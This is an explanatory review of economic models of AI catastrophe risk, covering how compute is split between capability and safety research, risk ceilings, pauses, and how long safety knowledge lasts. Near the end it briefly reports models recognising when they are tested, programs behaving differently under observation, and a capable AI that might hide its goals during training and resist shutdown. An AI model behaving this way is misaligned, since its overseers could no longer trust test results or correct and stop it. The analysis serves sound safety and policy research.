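All four papers use the scenario described earlier, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. A capability index rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

An AI company divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research (training stronger models), safety research and customers. Without regulation the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. With S for safety knowledge, on the logarithmic scale introduced earlier, the main equations are

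pace of capability = research productivity × √(compute for capability research)
growth of S = σ × learning multiplier
hazard rate = e^(−S) × (state hazard + step hazard × pace).

The learning multiplier is 1 at the usual 5 percent safety share and 2.74 if all compute goes to safety. Gan sets σ at 0.086 per month, so each month in which safety research gets its usual 5 percent lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. State hazard and step hazard correspond to the state risk and step risk of the first section, and both rise with capability. The danger therefore comes from technology rather than consumption, as Thorstad thought it should.

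Compute growth shortens the delay from any slowdown in capability research. If the company halves this research, it reaches the endpoint only four months later, in month 22 instead of month 18, because it has more compute when it goes through the later stages.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to slow AI development in the United States. In that example, development at full speed takes eighteen months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

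*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* derives the productivity of safety research from the drop from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assumes that the regulated case works like a twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate. To lower X from 1.39 to 0.51, the research has to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard each month.

That reading may give research too much credit, as Gan acknowledges. Assessors could also reduce risk by stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model.

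The 75 percent figure is also at the high end of estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure changes the risk levels below but has much less effect on the timing results, because those depend on the relative danger of different stages.

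### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. It also wants the leading country to stay ahead, which limits how long its companies can delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a regulator can promise both the cap and the lead.

The paper's ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months:

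minimum time = ln(final hazard / ceiling) / (fastest growth of S).

The company has thirty months, eighteen at full speed and twelve of permitted delay. Research productivity can therefore be as low as 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted value and still suffice. Below that, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

In a flow model, a company could meet any ceiling on the first day by spending enough. Here, meeting a ceiling ten times as strict takes almost ten more months, even for a company that already uses every chip for safety research.

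### Learn, then replay

The 0.57 figure is a minimum because it leaves no compute for developing the AI. Gan also describes a policy, learn-then-replay, that provides for both safety research and AI development. For twelve months the company stops developing stronger models and devotes all its compute to safety research. Then it follows the original full-speed schedule, one year late.

Compute has quadrupled by the time development resumes, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the other seven-eighths can stay in safety research. This policy satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

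Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at a research productivity of 0.69, and a 2 percent risk at the fitted productivity. The risk at full speed is 75 percent, but that figure assumes productivity above 0.69, so comparing it with the 8 percent understates the benefit of learn-then-replay.

Customers receive nothing for the thirty months. Gan estimates the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The percentage is this low only because compute keeps doubling, so most of that value comes in the later years.

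If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version that takes less from customers is enough. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers still lose about half of their services in the first two years, but 4.1 percent over five years. The risk is 8 percent.

The model leaves out the company's finances. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for compute that doubles every six months. If its compute stopped growing at month 12, repeating the original schedule would use all the company's compute by month 30, leaving none for safety research.

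### Why a monthly ceiling protects so little

A hazard of 0.049 a month for thirty months adds up to X = 1.48, or a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. A plan can therefore meet both the ceiling and the deadline and still carry slightly more total risk than full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan compares the ceiling with other rules, most of them based on the AI Futures Project's proposals. Each rule in the table delays AI by at most a year. Gan rescales the danger so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every column.

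| Rule | Risk, main scenario | Risk if only half of early knowledge still works on the final model | Risk if research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 16% | 28% | 60% |
| One-year pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 33% | 54% |
| Compute moved from customers to safety, no delay | 46% | 54% | 68% |
| One-year pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 66% | 69% |
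| Monthly ceiling | 65% | 77% | over 99% |
| Capability research restricted to older models | 68% | 75% | 87% |

The ceiling does badly because it changes nothing until the danger is already high. In the main scenario, the company develops at full speed for thirteen months before it reaches the ceiling. It then stays there for about seventeen months while safety research catches up, which adds about 0.83 to X. When research is weak, the company must stay at a dangerous level of capability longer, and the total risk can exceed the risk of developing at full speed throughout.

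The minimum shares do best in the main scenario. They hold capability research to 7.7 percent of compute from the start and raise safety research to 25 percent, so safety knowledge builds up while the AI is still fairly safe to operate.

### Who should pay

A lab can free up compute for safety research by cutting either customer services or capability research. Gan's paper models this choice with a regulator who minimizes the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the eighteen months, or about two months' worth.

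If a lab takes compute from capability research, it delays every later model, which exposes people to the existing models for longer but gives safety research more time. Taking the compute from customers instead leaves the development schedule unchanged.

In arguing for speed, Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only the longer exposure that slowing down causes. In Gan's scenario, the knowledge gained in the extra time matters more. At the allocation Gan examines, cutting capability research by one percentage point of compute lowers X by 0.010 through the extra time for learning and raises it by 0.002 through the longer exposure. These figures exclude any benefit from using the freed compute for safety.

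Whether slower development by itself reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is. At a tenth of the fitted productivity, the gain from learning is 0.006 and the loss from exposure is 0.009, so slower development adds risk. Above about 16 percent of the fitted productivity, it reduces risk.

A unit of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it is taken from capability research than if it is taken from customers. But the loss to customers can also be 68 percent larger, because capability research finishes later and the company has to wait longer to offer them the compute it was using for that research. Taking safety compute from customers then achieves the same reduction in hazard with a smaller loss to them. If customers couldn't use the freed compute anyway, they would lose much less from the delay, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research.

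The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan cites the registration statement that the AI company Anthropic filed in October 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that capability research is the better place to take compute from, but the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

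### Why safety spending comes early

When the compute for safety research is taken from serving customers, the timing of that research matters more than whether capability research also gives up compute. If the company raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute and keeps it there, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it takes the same total compute from serving customers but uses most of it at the beginning, the risk falls to 51 percent. Letting it also cut capability research lowers the risk by at most another percentage point. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the early program would reduce it to 14 percent.

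In the early program, the company starts by devoting more than a third of its compute to safety research. It reduces the share in steps until it returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability index, around month 15.

Gan derives a rule for the ratio of the safety share to the customer share. While neither share is at a limit and the productivity of safety research stays constant, the growth rate of the ratio is

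−2 × (hazard now / hazard still ahead) − growth of compute − 2.3 × pace of capability + 2 × discount rate.

The first term is negative because knowledge gained later has less danger left to reduce. Compute growth lowers the ratio because a given share of compute serves more customers each month, while the same share spent on safety research produces no more knowledge than before. Capability growth lowers it because better models make each unit of customer compute more valuable. Only discounting favors waiting, and its effect over eighteen months is tiny. Compute growth and discounting together make the ratio fall by at least 10.5 percent a month.

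In the growth models, by contrast, safety spending comes late. The stock of knowledge explains part of the difference. If protection lasted only as long as the spending, spending would follow the current hazard. At full speed the hazard rises about 250-fold over the eighteen months, while the value to customers of a given share of compute rises only about ninefold, so the company would do most of its safety work at the end.

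But a lasting stock does not guarantee early spending, as Aschenbrenner's 2019 model showed. Gan's result also needs the three other assumptions listed earlier, some of which look less secure than others.

Gan counts the value of services equally at every date and measures it by the square root of the amount supplied, which corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the growth models. Giving up 1 percent of services therefore loses more value as services grow, so the loss is smallest if the sacrifice is made at the start.

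If γ were above 1, growth in compute and quality would delay safety spending instead, as long as the customer share stayed steady. Gan cites estimates of demand for AI output that imply a γ just below 1. At that value, the growth of services would hardly affect the timing, though the estimates cover only short-run responses to prices.

Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level, for example because an AI still under control helps align its successors. When Gan lets some danger continue, the safety share still falls relative to the customer share, but more slowly.

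The remaining assumption is that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety research, not the amount. If the part of learning that needs compute grew with the square root of the amount instead, compute growth would no longer favor early spending, but the shrinking danger ahead and the improving quality of services still would.

The two patterns can also both hold, because they cover very different periods. A society might spend little on safety for a century while it is poor, then put most of its safety effort into the first months of a rapid AI takeoff.

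### When knowledge doesn't carry over to stronger models

Ordinary forgetting, at 5 percent a year, would remove only about 7 percent of the initial stock of knowledge over eighteen months. Progress that makes knowledge obsolete, as in the last section, is a greater threat. In Gan's version, only half of what a company knew at the start still protects it at the end.

Learn-then-replay then needs research 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value. At the fitted value itself, the final model would break the ceiling.

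*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also compares start dates for a one-year pause that shifts compute from capability research to safety. After the pause, development continues on its original schedule, one year late. In two of the cases below, stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
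|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Poor transfer roughly doubles the risk that remains after the pause, but it hardly changes when to pause. Waiting helps noticeably only if research also becomes much more productive, and even then it gains just three percentage points.

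A fixed date for the pause might still be hard to reconcile with a ceiling. In the last case, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy it. If the pause starts earlier, a year of research can't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final model, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the ceiling.

The companion paper on who should pay has similar results. In Gan's model, a safety share of 14.5 percent removes 37 percent of cumulative risk when all knowledge carries over and 29 percent when half does. The safety share still falls relative to the customer share. This would reverse only if knowledge transferred poorly and research also became more productive.

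A regulator who doesn't know how well knowledge transfers therefore loses little by choosing a constant rule in advance. In Gan's tests at the main service budget, this raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best constant rule for the true case. The gap reaches 5.9 points if safety research also speeds up capability research, because customers then lose less service than expected and the regulator could have set a stricter rule within the same budget.

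### Rivals and agreements to pause

In these calculations, a single company or regulator makes all the choices. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three companies competing for commercial leadership. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, they reach the endpoint in 18 months, and the risk is 75 percent. If all three had to follow the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

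The eighteen months is an input to Gan's model. Gan assumes the size of the prize, then sets how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it so that racing companies choose that speed. The 69 months depends on companies accumulating safety knowledge during the delay. If they learned nothing from research, going slower would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models.

Safety spending alone does less to offset the race. If every company had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research but could still race, the risk would be 54 percent. A company that slows down by itself also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

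Gan mentions a related 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. Safety improves with time in this model too, but the firms can't speed it up by paying for research. They can keep racing indefinitely only when the risk is low. Slowing down together is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities.

A pause between countries has to last long enough for safety research to be useful, and each side must be able to respond if the other secretly resumes development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret program could catch up in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond.

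The same growth in compute that makes learn-then-replay cheap also makes a long pause harder to police. In Gan's example, an agreement can hold for 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research, it can hold for 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. A one-year learning phase would fit within any of these limits, but the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, would exceed them all.

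## What safety spending buys and how long it lasts

Gan assumes that safety knowledge lasts, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their 2024 model that protection ends when the spending does. To choose between these assumptions, we would need to know how much protection a budget buys and how much of it remains years after the spending stops. Several researchers have estimated the first, but there is much less evidence on the second.

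### What $400 billion would buy

In the 2024 simulation, β is 2, so giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2 percent. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to estimate β from outside evidence and get a much higher value.

Their evidence comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, who propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They put the risk of catastrophe in that decade at 1.85 percent and expect the package to cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points, which multiplies it by about 0.946. The world will consume about $626 trillion over the same decade in present value, so it would keep 99.936 percent of its consumption. Then

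0.99936^β < 0.946, so β > 86.7.

The table shows what this does to the long-run results, with the simulation's other values unchanged.

| | β = 2 | β = 86.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the hazard | 0.4% | 0.98% |
| Years for the hazard to halve | 173 | 71 |
| Yearly growth of consumption | 0.8% | 1.97% |
| Years for the share of consumption kept to halve | 58 | about 2,000 |

The last row largely removes the implausible prediction that society will soon give up nearly everything it could consume. A higher β would hardly speed up the fall in the hazard, because the hazard can't fall faster than (γ − 1)g, or 1 percent a year. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which implies a β of about 490 and a fall of 0.997 percent a year.

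The higher β has a larger effect on the present. In year 75, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5 percent of consumption, and the hazard would be about 0.005 percent a year instead of 0.11 percent. The chance of surviving forever would be about 99.5 percent instead of 65 percent. The hazard would have been falling since the simulation began in 1949, so any peak would be in the past. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, it would be because governments have failed to buy cheap protection, not because people are too poor to want it.

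The estimate covers only the first 0.064 percent of consumption, but the long-run results depend on a society that gives up much more. The first measures may be the most effective. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's modified hazard function, which makes the first units of safety extremely productive, giving up 0.064 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by 2.6 percent, with β still at 2 and q at 0.5. That is about half of the 5.4 percent that Shulman and Thornley expect. The long-run fall would remain 0.4 percent a year.

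Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the exercise does not show that β is constant. They conclude only that safety spending has diminishing returns over some range, which they say would hold even if the estimate were wrong by three orders of magnitude. On their figures, however, the conclusion would fail if the estimate were too high by a factor of about 85 or more.

They also treat the 1.85 percent as the risk of an existential catastrophe, but Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their total includes a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century. Toby Ord, who supplied that figure, puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 percent.

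The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is itself a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The estimate is also a poor guide to AI safety, because AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their total but at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list.

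Shulman and Thornley count only the risk reduction within the decade, but they don't say that protection ends afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce that assumption by putting the estimate into a hazard function that includes current spending but not past spending.

### Jones's one-time AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) justifies a much larger budget, even though it assumes that safety spending is far less productive. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

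In the model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years. Until then, society spends a share s of its GDP each year on reducing the risk, and afterwards it spends nothing. The risk is

R × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

R is the risk without spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The product sT is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the remaining removable risk. Jones's baseline sets R at 1 percent, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years, so spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent.

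Society chooses s to balance the consumption it gives up against the remaining years of life it protects. Although the baseline places no value on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
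|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Catastrophe possible after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe possible after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times, with initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best safety budget was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of the draws, and the average was 8.1 percent. In 33 percent of the draws, the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With initial risks of up to 10 percent, the best budget was at least 1 percent of GDP in 86.5 percent of the draws.

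Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion a year in the United States, "straightforward to justify".

This conclusion does not depend on protection being cheap. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 1 percent of GDP on safety for ten years lowers the risk by about 3.4 percent, corresponding to a β of roughly 3.5. Shulman and Thornley's package is about 25 times as productive. Jones's figure is an assumption, so it does not show that Shulman and Thornley are wrong, but the gap shows how little agreement there is about what safety spending buys.

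In Jones's model, safety spending builds a stock of protection that never depreciates, so it is not a flow model. The risk depends on total spending over the period, so a dollar spent in the first year protects people on the final day as well as a dollar spent in the tenth. In Jones's words, "more years of investment can make up for less investment per year". But the danger ends on that final day, so whether protection lasts any longer makes no difference in the model.

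Adding depreciation to Jones's baseline changes the results less than one might expect. If society spends a constant share of GDP on safety and protection fades by 5 percent a year, the best share is still about 15.8 percent, and the remaining risk rises from 0.67 to 0.71 percent. If protection fades by 30 percent a year, most of the early spending is wasted, so the best share falls to about 7 percent and the remaining risk is 0.93 percent. At that rate, a society that could vary its spending would save more of it for the last few years.

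In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari objects that Jones's framework is static. Lashkari sketches a version in which society chooses each year how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on safety, and both choices affect society's later position. A stock of knowledge would fit naturally into that version. Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

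### A price that society pays for ever

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate even larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate the share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from advanced AI. With γ = 1, a 3 percent discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. It would give up 25 percent if the immediate risk were 1 percent, with a further 1 percent chance of extinction after fifty years. This second share stays above 10 percent for every growth rate and discount rate they try.

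These figures measure what safety is worth, not what it costs or how much a given budget would achieve. The payments continue forever, but most of the danger comes at the start, and later payments cannot reduce a risk that has already passed. The payments are therefore more like installments on a purchase than the running costs in a flow model. Growiec and Prettner do not model what would happen if the payments stopped.

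The results also depend on how much better life today is than death. Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation they consume about nine times that amount. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption in the first case and four times in the second.

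The difference most affects how much risk society should accept in exchange for rapid growth. With γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that the limit is a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for present consumption, it would be about 21 percent. Growiec and Prettner's result on safety spending changes less, because most of the value of removing the risk comes from the assumed growth. When γ = 1, removing a 10 percent risk would be worth about 70 percent of consumption instead of 87.5 percent.

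### Asteroid defense

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, compares these sums with actual government spending on another threat to everyone, asteroid impacts. NASA's DART mission changed the course of a harmless asteroid in 2022, which is some evidence that the United States could deflect a dangerous one.

Chevalier puts the chance that an asteroid destroys the United States, or a large part of it, at about 2.4 in a million per year without any defense. As a rough guess, American spending has "permanently halved" that risk, though surveillance still needs funding. If the program cost $3 billion and we count ten years of benefits, the government paid about $0.75 million for each American life it can expect to save. That is a tenth of the value Jones would use over the same period.

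Governments may spend far less on existential safety than these models recommend, even when the public approves. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defense. One explanation is that every country benefits when one deflects an asteroid, so each has less reason to pay for it. Another is that voters find it hard to judge tiny probabilities. AI risk is even harder to judge because, unlike asteroid risk, it can't be calculated from orbits.

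Chevalier distinguishes between two ways rich countries can make AI safer. They can pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Other countries can use the results without paying, so the world ends up with too little of this research, but what gets done still protects people. Rich countries can instead restrict their own AI development, but others may then speed up and take more risks to gain an advantage, in which case the restraint may protect nobody.

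### The value left after a program ends

Chevalier assumes that safety spending buys permanent protection but counts only the first ten years of it. Shulman and Thornley also stop counting after ten years. If protection outlasts the spending, both calculations leave out part of the benefit.

If a safety program's effect fades by a share d each year after the program ends, and the danger stays the same, the remaining protection adds up to 1/d years at the program's final level. That is 20 years at 5 percent depreciation and 3.3 years at 30 percent. In a flow model it is zero, because protection depends only on current spending.

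The table applies this to a ten-year program. The third column assumes the program has its full effect from the first day. The fourth assumes that protection builds up from nothing under a constant budget, as research does in the basic stock model.

| Depreciation rate | Further years of effect | Total benefit compared with first ten years, full effect at once | Total benefit compared with first ten years, gradual build-up |
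|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 4.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 5% | 20 | 3.0 times | 4.7 times |
| 15% | 6.7 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

With gradual build-up and 5 percent depreciation, nearly four-fifths of the benefit comes after the program ends, so an evaluation at the end of the tenth year would miss that share.

Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting the total by 7 percent a year for ten years, they put the benefit at $646 billion. On these cautious assumptions, they say, a $1 trillion program with the same effect would be too expensive for the United States alone.

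But suppose the program had its full effect throughout the decade and its protection then faded by 5 percent a year. Even with the 7 percent discount rate, the benefit would rise to about $1.2 trillion, and the program would be worth its cost. If the protection faded by 30 percent a year instead, the benefit would be about $820 billion, which is less than the program would cost.

The further benefit exists only if the danger continues, and in Jones's model it does not. If the danger grows over time, the remaining knowledge is worth more than the table shows.

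### Running costs and lasting knowledge

Most real safety work provides some protection that ends when the funding does and some that lasts. For example, Shulman and Thornley list the costs of a proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would test waterways and wastewater across the United States for new pathogens. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, so running costs would make up 85 percent of the spending over ten years.

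The largest item on the list is about $176 billion for the Biden administration's biodefense plans. The plans include prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and these could remain useful for many years. They also include better protective equipment, which wears out. Shulman and Thornley do not divide the sum between the two, so we can't work out from their estimate what share of the package would last.

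The table sorts some common kinds of safety work in this way.

| Work | What stops with the funding | What remains for a time | What makes it lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Sampling and analysis | Detection methods and equipment | New pathogens, wear |
| Vaccine platforms | Making and distributing doses | Designs and manufacturing knowledge | Mutation, loss of skilled staff |
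| Monitoring AI systems in use | Reviewing alerts and responding to them | Monitoring software | AI systems that behave in new ways |
| Security at AI companies | Guards and security staff | Secure hardware and procedures | New methods of attack |
| Alignment research | Applying methods to each new model | The methods | Models too capable for people to supervise |
| Interpretability | Analyzing each new model | Techniques and general findings | New model designs |

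A vaccine platform is a vaccine-making method that scientists can adapt quickly to a new pathogen. Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behavior.

In many of these cases, the lasting part is useless without the part that needs continuous funding. Monitoring software, for example, achieves little if nobody responds to its alerts. If all funding stopped, this protection would disappear almost as fast as in a flow model, but once funding resumed, it would come back faster than in a pure stock model. After a five-year break with 5 percent annual depreciation, about 78 percent of the knowledge would remain, and new staff could start using it at once.

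Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, a hybrid of the two, describes this better, but it would need a depreciation rate for its safety ideas.

Some measures fit neither category. Shulman and Thornley mention a proposal to take American land-based nuclear missiles off high alert, which would need little yearly spending and no new knowledge. The change would last until a government reversed it, which could happen quickly in a crisis, when the protection would matter most.

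### Whether AI safety work carries over to newer models

The depreciation rate for AI safety depends mainly on how well today's work applies to later systems. The evidence on this is mixed and varies by method and test.

Some safety methods have lasted through large changes in AI. In 2017, researchers used human judgments of behavior to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and developers later adapted the approach to chatbots. But it relies on people being able to tell good behavior from bad. Growiec and Prettner write that there is a consensus that it will not scale to AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. If so, a constant depreciation rate would describe the method badly, because it could keep most of its value for years and then lose it just when the danger was greatest.

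Interpretability research also carries over in part. Its techniques are lasting knowledge that researchers can often apply to new models. They usually have to repeat the analysis, though, because a map of one model's internal features does not describe the next one. The map may be useful only while people use the model it describes.

Tests seem to lose their usefulness faster. Once models pass nearly every case in a test, it no longer helps developers tell safer models from more dangerous ones. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have also reported that newer models more often recognize when they are being tested, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Shulman and Thornley cite a simpler early example, in which computer programs avoided a penalty for reproducing by behaving differently under observation.

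Developers have so far dealt with misbehaving AI systems by shutting them down or changing the goals they train them on. A much more capable system might hide its real goals during training and resist being shut down. These safeguards would then fail with little warning, even though they had worked on every earlier system.

Progress in AI makes old safety work obsolete, but stronger AI could also help with new safety research, which may make it cheaper. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the amount of help as unknown.

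None of the studies discussed here measures a depreciation rate for AI safety knowledge. Cook guesses 3 percent a year, and Gan assumes in one case that half of the early knowledge stops working. Economists often use about 15 percent a year for business research, but that rate mainly reflects how quickly an invention stops earning money for its owner rather than how quickly it stops working.
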